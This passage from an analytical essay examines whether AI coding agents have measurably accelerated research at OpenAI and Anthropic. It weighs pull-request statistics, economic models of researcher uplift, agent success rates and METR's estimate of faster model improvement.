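| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% (5.7–9.2) | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) |
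| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% (16.0–20.1) | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% (22.7–27.7) | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) |

Between July and the end of 2025, the share of OpenAI's engineers using Codex rose from about half to nearly all, but the share of days with at least 24 hours' worth of work rose only from 0.7% to 1.0%, or from about three days to six. That share then rose to 5.1% in early 2026 and 8.2% in the second quarter. If AI caused the increase, most of its effect on this repository came after DevDay, which fits Brockman's date of December. At the time of the keynote, Codex seems to have been much more widely used than it was useful to the engineers who had adopted it.

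The table does not refute the 70% figure, because it covers only unusually large days. An engineer who went from three hours' worth of work a day to five would produce 67% more without reaching either threshold. The 41 contributors were also building Codex itself, so they may have used it more heavily than other staff. They also worked on a new, fast-growing codebase.

Epoch AI says its results suggest that AI helped but are not causal evidence. The three models largely agreed on which pull requests were bigger, but for the typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. METR had found that a similar method came within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but METR's models read full records of the agents' work, so that check does not apply to Epoch AI's version. Splitting the hours by day adds another error, because an engineer who worked on a change for three days and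 saved it only on the last would appear to have done all the work that day.

Even accurate estimates would give only an upper limit on the time that AI saved. Without AI, engineers would have written something simpler or skipped the change rather than spend 30 hours on what now takes an afternoon. Epoch AI also notes that a longer or more complex change isn't necessarily more valuable.

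## Whether more code has meant faster research

Suppose a researcher spends 30% of the week coding and the rest reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. If Codex makes the coding 1.7 times as fast and changes nothing else, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 70 hours plus 30 divided by 1.7, or just under 88 hours. Research is then about 14% faster, rather than 70%. Even if Codex wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 70 hours, so research could go at most about 1.43 times as fast. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, argue similarly about science in general that speeding up some tasks may do little for overall progress while other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

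The arithmetic assumes that researchers keep the same mix of tasks, so each project needs as much code as before. In practice people do more of a task when it gets easier. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which one to try. A standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas allows for this. It assumes that researchers still spend 30% of their time coding but get more code for it, which gives a speedup of 1.7 to the power 0.3, or about 1.17. That is close to the 1.14 from the fixed mix, but the gap widens as coding gets faster. If coding became ten times as fast, the fixed mix would give a speedup of 1.37 and Cobb-Douglas would give about 2.

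If every project needs the same amount of code as before, code output can grow only as fast as research does, which in this example means by 43% at most. So if Codex caused the whole 70% rise in output at OpenAI, either the engineers had spent more than 41% of their time coding before Codex, or they were putting more code or more pull requests into each project.

### Kwa's argument from Anthropic's code

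In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that a large enough rise in code output implies a large rise in research output. He used data from Anthropic, which had reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Kwa estimated the "researcher uplift", meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything to achieve as much without AI. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the other half. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift is then the increase in code output raised to the power of coding's share of time, so an eightfold increase gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

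Kwa then used a more general model, which doesn't assume that the split of time stays the same. It has an extra parameter, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. Nobody knows its value for AI research, so he calculated what an eightfold rise would imply at a range of values.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
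|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding as they get faster at it. Producing eight times the code then takes an enormous gain in speed, which also frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough. Kwa found it implausible that Anthropic's staff coded more than 23 times as fast or spent less than 17% of their time coding, so he ruled out elasticities below 0.5. If the mix of tasks were completely fixed, the elasticity would be zero and code output could at most double.

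AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that a large training run depends on. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI speeds up low-stakes code 27-fold, it speeds up high-stakes code threefold. Under this assumption, the modelled uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The estimate stays above two partly because Kwa assumed that coding had taken 50% of researchers' time, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. At 30%, the basic model would give about 1.87, and any share below a third would give less than two. On the other hand, he counted no gain outside coding. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise to 3.22.

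The larger doubt is whether a line of code in 2026 was worth as much as a line in 2023. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls "sketchy", is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it would be without padding. If so, the real rise is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubted that padding could account for much more than a factor of two. Output per contributor had reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters without the models' code becoming much wordier.

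Kwa also took into account low-value code like that Greenblatt had described at Anthropic, and people coding more than they should because it has become fun. He still thought the uplift was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

Others at METR disagreed, according to the note. Nate Rush, who had worked on the 2025 trial, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from one metric. Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase might be closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic model would then give an uplift of about 1.6. In a separate analysis the same month, METR (2026) wrote that code output "is difficult to map to productivity in R&D", and gave Anthropic's eightfold figure as an example.

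Even a correct estimate of researcher uplift would overstate how much faster AI improves, because researchers also need chips. Kwa borrowed a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who had examined Anthropic's 90% claim. Progress in the formula depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. That may be why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, even though it was merging several times as much code as before.

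The same calculation gives a much smaller uplift for OpenAI's 70% rise in pull requests. If engineers spent half their time coding, the uplift is about 1.3, ranging from 1.2 at an elasticity of 2 to 1.4 at an elasticity of 0.5. With a fixed supply of chips, AI progress would then go about 12% to 20% faster. Even these figures assume that Codex caused the whole rise and that pull requests were as large and as useful as before.

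### OpenAI's measurements in September 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven months after DevDay, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

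*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the figure as one that fixes it in the same time. The figure therefore doesn't show that research is going three times as fast, or four times with the humans' work added.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose along with Codex use, and in August 2026 it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of chips had grown a great deal, and researchers with more chips could run more experiments without help from agents.

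Some of the less prominent evidence is more persuasive because it concerns a bottleneck outside coding. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had gone. Fewer people attended the sessions that several teams held to help colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. If agents were answering those questions, researchers were probably losing less time waiting for colleagues, and the colleagues had more time for other work. High-level planning, however, still accounted for very little of what the agents wrote.

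In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had met its research-intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. The definition sets no minimum success rate and does not require the system to work alone. During the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This fits the definition, but it means much of the work still took up a researcher's attention.

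To judge whether agents succeeded, OpenAI had an AI system classify researchers' sessions with them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those whose real outcome was uncertain. If failures were harder to confirm than successes, leaving out the uncertain cases would make the agents look better than they were. The difficulty groups also depend on estimates of human time, which a classifier can get wrong.

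OpenAI wrote that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". As agents take over more tasks, it added, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and slow progress more. Still, OpenAI considered the findings consistent with a broad impression among its staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

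### The November update

By October the agents were succeeding more often without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These gains could have come from better models or from researchers learning what to delegate, since OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks had changed. The mix matters because success rates varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model for its users). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, increasing monitoring from a fifth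 of the tasks to half would raise the overall success rate from about 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

The gap between 79% and 25% also counts against the idea that AI has already solved the coding part of research. OpenAI's agents were much better at monitoring someone else's run than at writing the software that serves a model. Writing it is ordinary engineering in that somebody can specify what the software should do, but the software has to run fast on a huge number of chips, and a small mistake can be expensive.

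Meanwhile, researchers' median AI use reached $2,400 a day in October, about four times the mid-August figure, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. This increase in use plainly did not make OpenAI's research four times as fast.

Researchers told OpenAI that the agents had poor research judgment, and they complained about "AI slop". When OpenAI sampled ideas from the work behind its GPT-6 Astra model, the researchers credited them to people. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

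In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, that means six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The resemblance to Altman's 70% is a coincidence. Developers in METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge what AI does for them, but the survey question did cover a team's whole work and not just its code.

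The writer Ramez Naam drew a much more sceptical conclusion from the November data. Forecasters often measure AI progress by the longest task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that benchmark scores implied a length of 26.7 hours by 1 September at 80% reliability, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's real work.

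This is a serious problem for anyone who expects benchmark scores to translate directly into research. It matters less for how much time agents save, because a researcher can gain a good deal from an agent that fails half the time if its failures are easy to spot and it can try again. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. If nobody could have completed a fifth of them, 80% would be a perfect score, and agents would look incapable at any task length where they scored slightly less.

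### Inputs, activity and results

Spending and agent runtime measure inputs, or how much AI a company puts into research. Pull requests, merged lines, experiments and completed tasks measure activity. How fast the company's models improve would be one measure of results. At DevDay, OpenAI reported an input measure (the share of engineers who used Codex) and an activity measure (the number of pull requests they merged), but no measure of results.

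The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups its measures differently, listing lines of code changed and research experiments under "Outputs" next to an index of model capability. Code is an output of engineering, but a lab can change more lines and run more experiments without getting a better model, so of the three, only the index measures a result of research.

METR tried to measure results directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold estimate behind the forecasts for 2027. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October and used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025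 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's guess about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models were starting to reach the top of the scale on them.

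With those reservations, the result supports Kwa more than his critics. His basic model implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.77, and METR's estimate implies about 1.7. Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa had used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Kwa's and METR's estimates both have wide margins of error, so they could agree by chance. They also concern Anthropic, whose code output had risen eightfold, whereas OpenAI reported a 70% rise in pull requests at DevDay.
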